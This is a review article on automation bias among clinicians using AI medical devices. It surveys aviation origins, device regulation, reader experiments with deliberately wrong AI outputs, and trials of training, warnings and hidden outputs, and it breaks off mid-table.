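# Automation bias among staff who use AI medical devices: training, regulation and human oversight

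## What automation bias is, and who is responsible for AI medical devices

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists first described it in pilots in the 1990s. It now matters in medicine because hospitals and clinics use a growing number of machine learning devices, which rely on models fitted to data such as thousands of past scans. Such a device may mark a suspicious spot on a mammogram or move a possible stroke to the top of a radiologist's list. When the device is wrong, clinicians sometimes accept its output even though they would have found the right answer without it.

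The usual safeguard for AI medical devices is human oversight. Manufacturers mostly leave the final decision to the clinician, and hospitals can monitor a device's performance over months. This arrangement leaves open whether these people have the training to manage automation bias, and what their checking can add once the device is more accurate than they are.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a machine had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. An error of omission is missing something because the device did not flag it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* mentions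 reports that the bias is strongest when the machine's output is "normal".

Despite its name, a commission error can consist of doing nothing. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) gave 120 medical students simulated prescribing software that was sometimes wrong. Students made a commission error when they withheld a safe medicine after a false alert, and an omission error when they prescribed a harmful one because no alert appeared. They made both errors more often when the software was wrong, and correct alerts reduced the number of harmful prescriptions.

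### From cockpits to clinics

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised "glass cockpit" aircraft fly scenarios in which the automation could mislead them. The paper describes the bias as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that the pilot relies on the cue instead of checking the instruments.

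*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, tested whether such misses were more than ordinary inattention. Eighty students each handled 100 events in a simple flight simulation, and half the students had a monitoring aid that told them when to respond. The aid stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid knew that it could fail and that their gauges never did. They still missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.

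Early clinical decision support (software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a patient) ran mostly on fixed rules. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* lists drug-interaction checks, dosing aids and threshold alerts among the examples. Researchers found automation bias in medicine too. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's 2012 review of 74 papers, quoted in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, called it a "fairly robust and generic effect" across fields. An earlier review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reported it in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals.

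In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) thought that complacency, in which the operator feels safe and stops looking, was a common explanation of automation bias but too simple and rather unfair to the operator. The software they had studied, which places prompts on mammograms, reduced errors by some readers on some cases and increased errors by some readers on others. It could do harm even when readers openly mistrusted it.

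According to Alberdi and colleagues, readers can miss a cancer without over-relying on the tool. When a designer makes the tool more sensitive, it usually produces more false prompts. Readers spend time working out why each prompt is there and search the rest of the image less thoroughly. They say a cancer can also be missed when a reader who would have recalled a patient over a borderline feature waits to see whether the software prompts it. If they are right, telling clinicians to be vigilant will not solve the whole problem, because part of it comes from the tool's settings.

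### Relying too little, and relying well

Clinicians can also err by rejecting or ignoring correct outputs, which is called under-reliance or algorithm aversion. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley called relying too much on automation "misuse" and neglecting it "disuse". A familiar cause of disuse in hospitals is alert fatigue, where software produces so many irrelevant warnings that staff stop reading them. People may also reject an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it forecasts better than a human. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* discusses these findings alongside others in which people, especially non-experts, gave algorithmic advice a great deal of weight. Neither reaction is universal, and much depends on the task and on what the person has seen the algorithm do.

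Calibrated reliance means accepting outputs when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. A clinician who accepts everything from a very accurate device may score well without being calibrated, because they are not telling right outputs from wrong ones. Calibrated reliance differs from trust, which is an attitude. A doctor may distrust a system and still have to use it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 studies that measured this kind of reliance by what people did, but researchers still do not agree on how to score it. Twenty of the studies used novices, so the measures come largely from people unlike the clinicians who use medical devices.

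*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out a strict way to count over-reliance, which includes only cases where a person first gives a correct answer, then receives wrong advice and switches to it. If the person and the machine agreed from the start, the final answer isn't evidence of reliance, because the person may have made the same mistake independently. Auditors who find that a radiologist and a device were wrong about the same scan therefore need some record of what the radiologist would have concluded alone before they can attribute the error to automation bias.

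A device can cause automation bias and still help the person using it. In an invented example, a device is wrong on 10 of 100 scans, and the same reader reads all 100 twice, once with the device and once without it.

| | Correct alone | Correct with the device |
|---|---|---|
| 10 scans where the device is wrong | 8 | 5 |
| 90 scans where the device is right | 72 | 84 |
| All 100 scans | 80 | 89 |

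On these numbers, automation bias makes staff get three more cases wrong, but the device helps them get twelve more right elsewhere, for a net gain of nine. Someone who looked only at the top row, where accuracy falls from 80% to 50%, might wrongly conclude that the device does harm.

The result depends on how often the device is wrong. Each wrong output lowers the expected number of correct readings by 0.3 (8/10 minus 5/10), and each right output raises it by about 0.13 (84/90 minus 72/90). If the reader's habits stay the same, the gains and losses cancel when the device is wrong on about 31 scans in 100. Experiments can come close to that figure. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a mammography study in which the advice was wrong on 12 of 40 test cases (30%), far above the rate in clinical use.

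The table also gives all mistakes the same weight. If the three lost cases were cancers and the twelve gained were healthy patients spared a recall, many people would not accept the trade-off.

The students in Skitka's study showed the same pattern as the invented example. Despite their misses, those with the aid handled an average of 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.68 for those without it. The aid alone was right on 88, so the students barely improved on it, even with working gauges in front of them. The reader in the example got 89 right, one fewer than the device alone.

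### What counts as a machine-learning medical device

Whether software counts as a medical device depends on its intended purpose. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) calls a medical device "machine learning-enabled" if it uses machine learning, in part or in whole, to achieve that purpose. Under European guidance, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains, software's status depends on whether it does more than store or transmit data, is meant to benefit individual patients, and has a medical purpose. Software that checks a patient's own data for dangerous drug combinations can qualify. The weakness of relying on purpose is that the manufacturer states it, and may describe a product as merely informing a decision when clinicians in practice let the output drive it.

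The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries by September 2026, and none of the devices used generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. In Europe, a language-model product for searching guidelines and medical literature was approved as a device in 2025, according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* Most devices do narrower work. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,016 authorisations and found that the most common use was taking measurements from images, though its share has been falling.

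Authorisation does not guarantee clinical testing. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 903 devices that the FDA had approved by August 2024, which found that 24% had no clinical performance study. Of the studies that manufacturers did carry out, only 8% were prospective and 2% were randomised trials.

AI medical devices are used in clinical work in three ways. Many advise the clinician on a case. The software marks a lesion or suggests a grade, and the clinician looks at the same image and decides, which can lead to both kinds of error.

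Triage software searches incoming scans for signs of conditions such as stroke and notifies the radiologist of suspicious ones, so that those can be read first. A radiologist still reads every scan, but if the software misses a stroke, that scan keeps its usual place in the queue, and a false alarm can delay the reading of another patient's scan.

A few devices act autonomously, meaning their output takes effect without a clinician reviewing each case. Macquarie University's *How machine learning is embedded to support clinician decision making* describes screening for diabetic eye disease, in which general practitioners can refer a patient on the device's result without interpreting the retinal photographs themselves. Because no clinician assesses the individual image, any undue acceptance of the device occurs among those higher up who decide to keep it running.

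In 2021, Lyell and colleagues at Macquarie University published an analysis of 49 machine-learning devices, including the retinopathy device, that the FDA had approved by February 2020. They classified each device by how much of a decision it handled. The count is now out of date, but the classification scheme is still useful.

| Stage the device takes over | Example | Devices |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Sharpening an MRI image | 4 |
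| Analysing information | Measuring the volume of brain structures | 14 |
| Selecting a decision | Marking a suspected breast cancer | 29 |
| Carrying out an action | Capturing an ultrasound image once its quality is good enough | 2 |

So more than half of the devices delivered a conclusion, not just information to help clinicians reach one. Lyell's group also graded the devices by how independent they were. Twenty-three were "assistive", meaning that a clinician had to confirm their output. Twelve supplied information that clinicians could use as it stood, and 14 supplied decisions that clinicians could act on. The group labelled those 14 "autonomous decision", but most were triage tools, so the label is looser than the sense of "autonomous" above. Many of the assistive devices reached a conclusion, such as the presence of disease, while their approved wording left responsibility for the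 diagnosis with the clinician. This wording gives clinicians the new task of checking the device's output.

*Role of AI in clinical decision-making* (2025) repeated the analysis for 104 devices from May 2021 to April 2023. Assistive devices made up 52%, compared with 47% in the earlier set, and devices that make autonomous decisions made up 21%, compared with 29%. The samples are small, so these differences may be noise, but they show no shift towards autonomy up to April 2023.

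### Who is responsible for what

The manufacturer, which the EU's AI Act calls the "provider", places the device on the market. It defines the intended purpose, chooses the data and the threshold at which the device raises a flag, designs the screen and writes the instructions. Several of the causes that Alberdi and colleagues identified arise from these choices. Human factors engineering, the practice of designing and testing products around how people perceive, decide and make mistakes, is mainly the manufacturer's responsibility.

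The deployer is the hospital, clinic or other body that uses the device. It chooses the product, fits it into daily work and decides who gets training. CIEHF's *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI*, a white paper from Britain's professional body for ergonomics, shows why these decisions matter. Google's software for diabetic eye disease had matched specialists on stored images, but in clinics in Thailand the lighting varied, and the system rejected photographs that human readers could have used. Staff retook them several times while patients waited, and slow internet connections caused backlogs.

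Somebody at the deployer also has to oversee the device locally by tracking its error rate and how often clinicians override it (decide against its output), and by having it corrected or switched off when necessary. The job may fall to a lead radiologist or a committee, or in a small practice to the same doctor who uses the device. Individual users cannot do it from their own cases alone, because they see the device's output one patient at a time. Sánchez recounts that hundreds of US hospitals ran a commercial sepsis model before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers then evaluated it across 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

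The clinician at the point of use accepts or overrides each output. Sánchez describes accountability for algorithmic support as spread across developers, deployers and users, and the exact legal duties differ by jurisdiction. According to Macquarie University's *How machine learning supports clinician decision making*, though, clinicians remain accountable for the patient's diagnosis and treatment whatever the AI contributed. University of York's *Considering human-machine interaction* adds that clinicians both use and supervise an autonomous system, and gives the example of an insulin pump in intensive care. The pump has managed patients with sepsis before, but this time it fails to detect that the patient needs tighter control of blood sugar. The clinician notices because the pump displays its reasons and because the clinician has been taught how it can go wrong. The manufacturer and the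 hospital have to provide that display and training.

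## Experiments in which the device is deliberately wrong

To measure automation bias, researchers need cases where they know the output is wrong and the clinician does not. They usually take past cases with a known diagnosis and control the output shown with each. Some invent the outputs and present them as an AI system's, while others run a real system and pick cases it got wrong. They then compare the clinicians' accuracy when the output is wrong with their accuracy when it is right, or with their accuracy on the same cases without the device.

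Experiments need to include unaided reading to show how much harm wrong advice does. If clinicians score 80% with right advice and 40% with wrong advice, part of the gap is the benefit of the right advice.

Experiments also differ in how they score automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors in breast imaging, counted every answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion, including those from trainees who would have made the same mistake alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) counted only cases that a pathologist had earlier judged correctly without the AI. Percentages from different experiments therefore can't be compared directly.

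### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the mammography study that Sánchez describes. The study is a few years old and did not test a real product, but reviewers still cite its figures. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned mammograms to categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

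| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were right, and experience made a visible difference only when the suggestions were wrong. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch had expected wrong suggestions to sway the less experienced readers, but was surprised that they also affected radiologists who averaged more than 15 years' experience.

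Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high on the scale. In these cases, they averaged 4.0 on the study's measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers. In a clinic, these errors would tend to lead to unnecessary follow-up for healthy women.

If all the percentages in the table come from the 40 test cases, the inexperienced group got about 62% of them right overall and the very experienced group about 71%. Anyone who had copied every suggestion would have got 70%. So the inexperienced readers did worse than the system they were supposed to check, and the very experienced readers did about as well as it.

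The study compared wrong suggestions with right ones, but not with unaided reading, so it cannot show how much of the difference in scores was harm from wrong suggestions and how much was the lost benefit of right ones. Right suggestions probably contributed to the 80% score, and a radiologist working alone might have scored lower on the same images.

### Cancers that the software does not mark

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, compared reading with and without commercial AI software. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with the software, which marked any region it gave a suspicion score of 10 or more out of 100. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the software missed 14 cancers and put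 false marks on 14 mammograms without cancer.

On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the median reader's sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) fell from 71% to 39%, or from ten cancers to five or six. These misses are errors of omission. The readers' eyes also came to rest slightly less often on these images, down from 0.47 to 0.44 times a second.

Surprisingly, false marks made readers less likely to recall cancer-free mammograms. The median reader correctly cleared 39% of the 14 cancer-free mammograms with false marks when using the software, and 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked an area for recall when they read it alone. Only two did so with the software, which put three marks on the image. The marks had low scores (35%, 35% and 10%), which may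 have reassured the readers.

The order of the rounds may also explain part of both changes, because all ten readers did the unaided round first. If they had become more reluctant to recall women by the second round, they would have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women whatever the software showed.

Taib's group advises manufacturers to set their thresholds so that the software misses fewer cancers, since readers may dismiss false marks. The group also warns against adding marks, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds on images with no marks to 34 seconds on images with four or more. It is hard to do both, since lowering the threshold usually adds false marks, which Alberdi and colleagues linked to missed cancers.

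### A device that gets steadily worse

A real device can work well for months and then fail, perhaps because of a technical fault or a change in the patients it is used on. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether clinicians would notice such a failure. Its 48 participants, whom the paper calls physicians, were 18 final-year medical students, 19 junior doctors and 11 experienced doctors. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its answers by hand.

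The recordings came in four blocks of ten. The AI was right on nine in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block, the researchers also paired each recording with a picture of a different one, as an extra clue that there was a malfunction.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Harder recordings do not explain the fall, because half of the participants classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer, and the accuracy of those unaided answers did not decline significantly. In the first block, participants were less accurate than the AI, which means they rejected some correct outputs. In the other three blocks, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than unaided clinicians, so they caught some of its errors but would have done better without it.

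Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale after ten wrong answers in a row. Participants got no feedback on whether an answer was right, so they could detect the failure only by trusting their own ears over the AI. Clinicians who find out about errors may react much more strongly. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, describes some in which trust collapsed after clinicians saw errors, even when the system was performing within expected limits.

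Asking for a judgement before showing the AI's output is a form of cognitive forcing, which covers procedures meant to keep clinicians thinking for themselves. Schlicker's group expected it to help participants override the AI, but it did not. In the last block, participants who judged first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Scores varied widely and each group had only 24 people, so the 12.5-point gap is less than two standard errors. The result is therefore weaker evidence that forcing did harm than that it failed to help.

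Participants' confidence may help explain why cognitive forcing failed. Among those who judged first, confidence in their unaided answers fell over the four blocks, while the accuracy of those answers held steady. The researchers suggest, tentatively, that the advertised 96% led participants to question their own judgement rather than the AI. In the last block, the AI contradicted every correct first judgement, which is a severe test of cognitive forcing, and a milder failure might give a different result. Everyone also saw the blocks in the same order, and the mismatched pictures were introduced at the same time as the drop to 0%, so the study can't separate their effects in the last block.

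### Patient outcomes that contradict the AI

Clinicians often learn later how a patient fared, which might correct their trust in a bad device. Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested this in two experiments with 105 and 118 physicians (*Doctors vs. Algorithms*, *PLOS Digital Health*, July 2026). Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 of them "highly sensitive" to a new drug and 30 "lowly sensitive". For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and then learned at once whether the patient had recovered.

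The patients' labels were unrelated to their recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating is the difference between the two recovery rates, which is 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

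| | Drug works equally for all | Drug does not work |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "lowly sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

The physicians followed the AI's labels when they prescribed, and still believed them after 60 patients. In the first experiment, they therefore withheld the drug from many patients who would have benefited. Neither the physicians' general attitudes to AI nor their views of this AI's reliability predicted how often they gave the drug.

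Part of the problem is that the physicians' own choices determined what they could learn. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how often such patients recover on their own. This explanation is weaker for the "lowly sensitive" patients in the second experiment, where the average physician treated about 11 and left 19 untreated. Treated and untreated patients recovered at the same rate, but the physicians still rated the drug at 47.

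Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, the drug or the patients beyond what they were shown, and may have assumed that someone had validated the system. Doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Vinas and colleagues argue that the recoveries were such a reason, and that the physicians should at least have based their effectiveness ratings on them. This seems right for the second experiment, but it does not show that AI in particular is at fault. People often come to believe that a useless treatment works when most patients recover anyway, whether or not an algorithm is involved. An earlier version of the study found the same pattern among members of the public, who saw labels that the researchers did not attribute to AI. The physicians were also recruited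 through an online survey platform, and their profession was self-reported.

The two experiments had 223 physicians between them. A separate study by Kücking and colleagues also had 223 participants, but these were healthcare professionals making simulated diagnoses. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that wrong AI recommendations pushed these participants' accuracy significantly below baseline.

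### Experience

In most experiments, as in Dratsch's, experience protected people to some extent. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers gave these scans a clean rating in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 clean ratings to 14, while very experienced readers gave 19 both times.

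*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) argues that junior doctors have the most to gain from correct alerts and the most to lose from wrong ones. A 2025 radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, supports only the second claim. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points among all participants and by 9.6 among students. When it was right, students' accuracy rose by 13.0 points, about the same as the 13.4 for all participants.

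Staff seem less likely to follow wrong advice when they have experience of the particular task. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes an older experiment by the same researchers, in which radiologists and doctors from internal and emergency medicine read chest X-rays with advice that was sometimes wrong. Both groups followed wrong advice, but the non-radiologists did so more. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found 13 studies that reported results separately for right and wrong advice. In these studies, experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow wrong advice. Experience made no difference in the heart-sound experiment, though only 11 of its participants were experienced doctors. General knowledge of AI may not be enough to prevent automation bias. Sánchez describes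 a trial in which a language model's errors misled physicians who had completed a course in AI literacy.

The chest X-ray researchers also told some doctors that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a radiologist. Wrong advice misled both groups. This suggests that some of what experiments record as automation bias is a more general tendency to accept advice.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) examined screening in which a second reader reviews a first opinion. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if it came from an AI as if it came from a human. Screening with an AI first opinion was still less accurate overall, at 80.8% compared with 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had set. Reviewing an opinion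 may make people more critical than reading an image with marks already on it.

### Time pressure and difficult cases

Rosbach's experiment is the most informative on time pressure. Twenty-eight pathology professionals, over half with more than 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown. The researchers had trained the AI on one set of images and then applied it to others, so its errors were real. It was accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

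The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, the level a sample needs for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), a pathologist moved from the correct side to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In another 29, a pathologist moved from the wrong side to the correct side after seeing a correct AI estimate. On average, estimates were still closer to the truth with the AI, by about two percentage points without the countdown and three with it. An AI can therefore make estimates slightly more accurate on average while still leading some pathologists to errors that could change a treatment decision.

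The 7% is a share of all assessments, including the many in which the AI was right, so the share would be higher among cases where the AI was wrong and the pathologist had been right. But someone who estimates the same image twice may cross a cut-off by chance. The study had no group that did both rounds unaided, so some of the 38 changes may not have been caused by the AI.

Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, as there were 19 with the countdown and 19 without it. The errors were larger with the countdown, when the final estimate missed the truth by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without it. Rosbach and colleagues did not test this difference statistically because there were so few cases.

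Their firmer evidence comes from all the assessments together. They modelled each final estimate as a weighted mix of the pathologist's own earlier figure and the AI's. Without time pressure, the pathologist's figure had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's 0.41. Under time pressure, the weights were nearly equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. A separate measure of reliance, on which 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its figure, also rose, from 0.48 to 0.54. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. Those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so a clinician's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are relying on it too much.

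An experiment outside medicine gave a similar result. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), people compared faces with the help of a simulated recognition system. On the items that the system got wrong, they became less accurate under greater time pressure but did not accept more of its errors. There were only two such items at each level of time pressure, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect. A countdown also only partly reproduces the pressure of a busy clinic, which comes from the number of patients waiting.

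There is less evidence on how task difficulty affects automation bias. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) describes a pathology experiment in which an AI assistant improved performance overall but led readers to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. Liu and colleagues, citing an earlier review, write that people defer more to outputs that are harder to check. Checking a proposed diagnosis can take as much work as making one, whereas checking a mark on a mammogram takes a glance. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians using AI support made the correct diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the AI was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. That gap is much smaller than the one for Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists, even though the task was hard, but the two experiments differ in too many ways for the comparison to show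 much about the effect of difficulty.

### Limits of reader experiments

Wrong outputs are far more common in these experiments than they should be in clinical use. The output was wrong for 30% of Dratsch's test cases, 47% of Taib's and half of the heart-sound recordings. Disease is also more common. Forty of Taib's 60 mammograms showed cancer, while standard screening found five cancers per 1,000 women in a Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews.

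As in the invented example of 100 scans, the total harm depends on how often the device is wrong. If readers are 60 percentage points less accurate when its suggestion is wrong, like Dratsch's inexperienced readers, they lose 18 correct readings in every 100 when the device is wrong on 30% of cases, but only three when it is wrong on 5%. This assumes that readers behave the same way at both error rates, and they may not. Frequent errors can make people more careful, and Schlicker and colleagues warn that long use of a very accurate system may increase trust in it. The experiments could therefore overestimate how many wrong outputs clinicians face and still underestimate how readily clinicians accept a wrong output when errors are rare.

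Dratsch, Schlicker and Vinas supplied the outputs themselves instead of using a real device. Researchers can put an invented error on any case, including an easy one, but a real device tends to fail on particular kinds of case, such as images unlike those in its training data. Rosbach's group used a working model partly for this reason, and Taib's used a commercial one.

No patient depended on any of these judgements, so the radiologists may have taken less care than usual. But they also had no interruptions and no full list of patients to get through, which might have made them more careful. Participants in the heart-sound study could not examine the patient or look up vital signs, either of which might have exposed the AI's errors.

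The samples are small, particularly for the most experienced staff. Dratsch's figure of 45.5% for very experienced radiologists comes from five people reading 12 mammograms each. Most participants used the device in only one or two sittings, so these experiments don't measure how reliance changes over a year of use. They also leave out whole professions. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, nobody has yet given sonographers deliberately wrong AI suggestions while they scan a patient.

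## Trials of training, warnings and explanations

A remedy for automation bias should help clinicians calibrate their reliance on a device, so that they reject its wrong outputs without also rejecting more of its correct ones. Many trials average the results for correct and wrong outputs together, so the overall score can improve even when clinicians do worse with one of the two.

Most of the recent trials also used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, not cleared medical devices. A chatbot writes a fluent answer when a doctor asks, while many devices add a mark or a score to every case. The trials are therefore a better guide to how doctors handle written advice than to how radiologists handle a box that software has drawn on a scan. They also can't show whether training on a specific device and its known weaknesses would work better than a general course on AI.

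### Training

The trial of AI-literate physicians that Sánchez mentions took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual references. Half the doctors got error-free recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases.

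| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), explains how reviewers scored doctors' reasoning. Doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, their final diagnosis and sensible next steps. The reviewers did not know which group a doctor belonged to.

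These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases where they appeared. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some never saw the errors. The effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

The trial shows that 20 hours of training does not remove automation bias. It can't show whether the training reduced the bias, because everyone in the trial had taken the course, and untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points or more.

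Other studies also lacked an untrained comparison group. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, another randomised trial, all 60 physicians had AI training. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave all 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then a case to solve with a chatbot. The students ranked their diagnoses before and after using it. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than the remaining students did, so they seemed to know that it had changed their minds but not whether the change was an improvement.

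No published trial in medicine appears to have compared how trained and untrained staff respond to wrong AI advice, or to have tested training in which staff practise with a device that fails. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, propose simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice. Such practice might achieve more than a lecture, since the students in Skitka's flight simulation already knew that their aid could fail and still missed events when it gave no alert.

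The missing experiment would not be hard to design. A hospital could randomly assign half its staff to the training, then show everyone the same mix of correct and incorrect AI outputs and score their responses to each kind separately.

### Warnings and confidence signals

Clinicians may take a course months before they see a wrong output, whereas a warning can appear beside the output itself. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice again contained planted errors in three of the cases. These doctors also had training, since the entry rules listed on ClinicalTrialsFinder under the same title required at least ten hours of instruction on language models.

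The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also got a two-part "nudge", a prompt that steers people without restricting their choices. First, the doctors saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests. Then each recommendation came with a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light. The researchers had based both on the average of ratings from three language models from different families. Doctors who got the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

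This is the best evidence so far that a warning can help, but the 7.6 points are an average across correct and incorrect advice. The doctors may have rejected more errors, accepted more correct recommendations, or improved at one while getting slightly worse at the other. It is also unclear which part of the nudge worked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists, among possible remedies, helping users form accurate expectations of a system, which the test scores were meant to do. But a high figure may have the opposite effect. In the heart-sound experiment, Schlicker's group suspected that an advertised accuracy of 96% had led clinicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

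The traffic light is also an AI output and can be wrong. The researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's advice, and other language models may detect planted errors more easily than mistakes they would all make. If the models all made the same mistake, a doctor would see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

A more drastic approach is to hide doubtful outputs. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 US hospital clinicians. The cases came from real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. An AI model scored the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and the clinicians decided which of the three to treat.

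Each clinician handled three cases alone and then six with the AI. One group saw every AI score, while the other saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong scores. The results cover the conditions whose AI scores the researchers had marked as potentially harmful.

| | No AI | Harmful scores shown | Harmful scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
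| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

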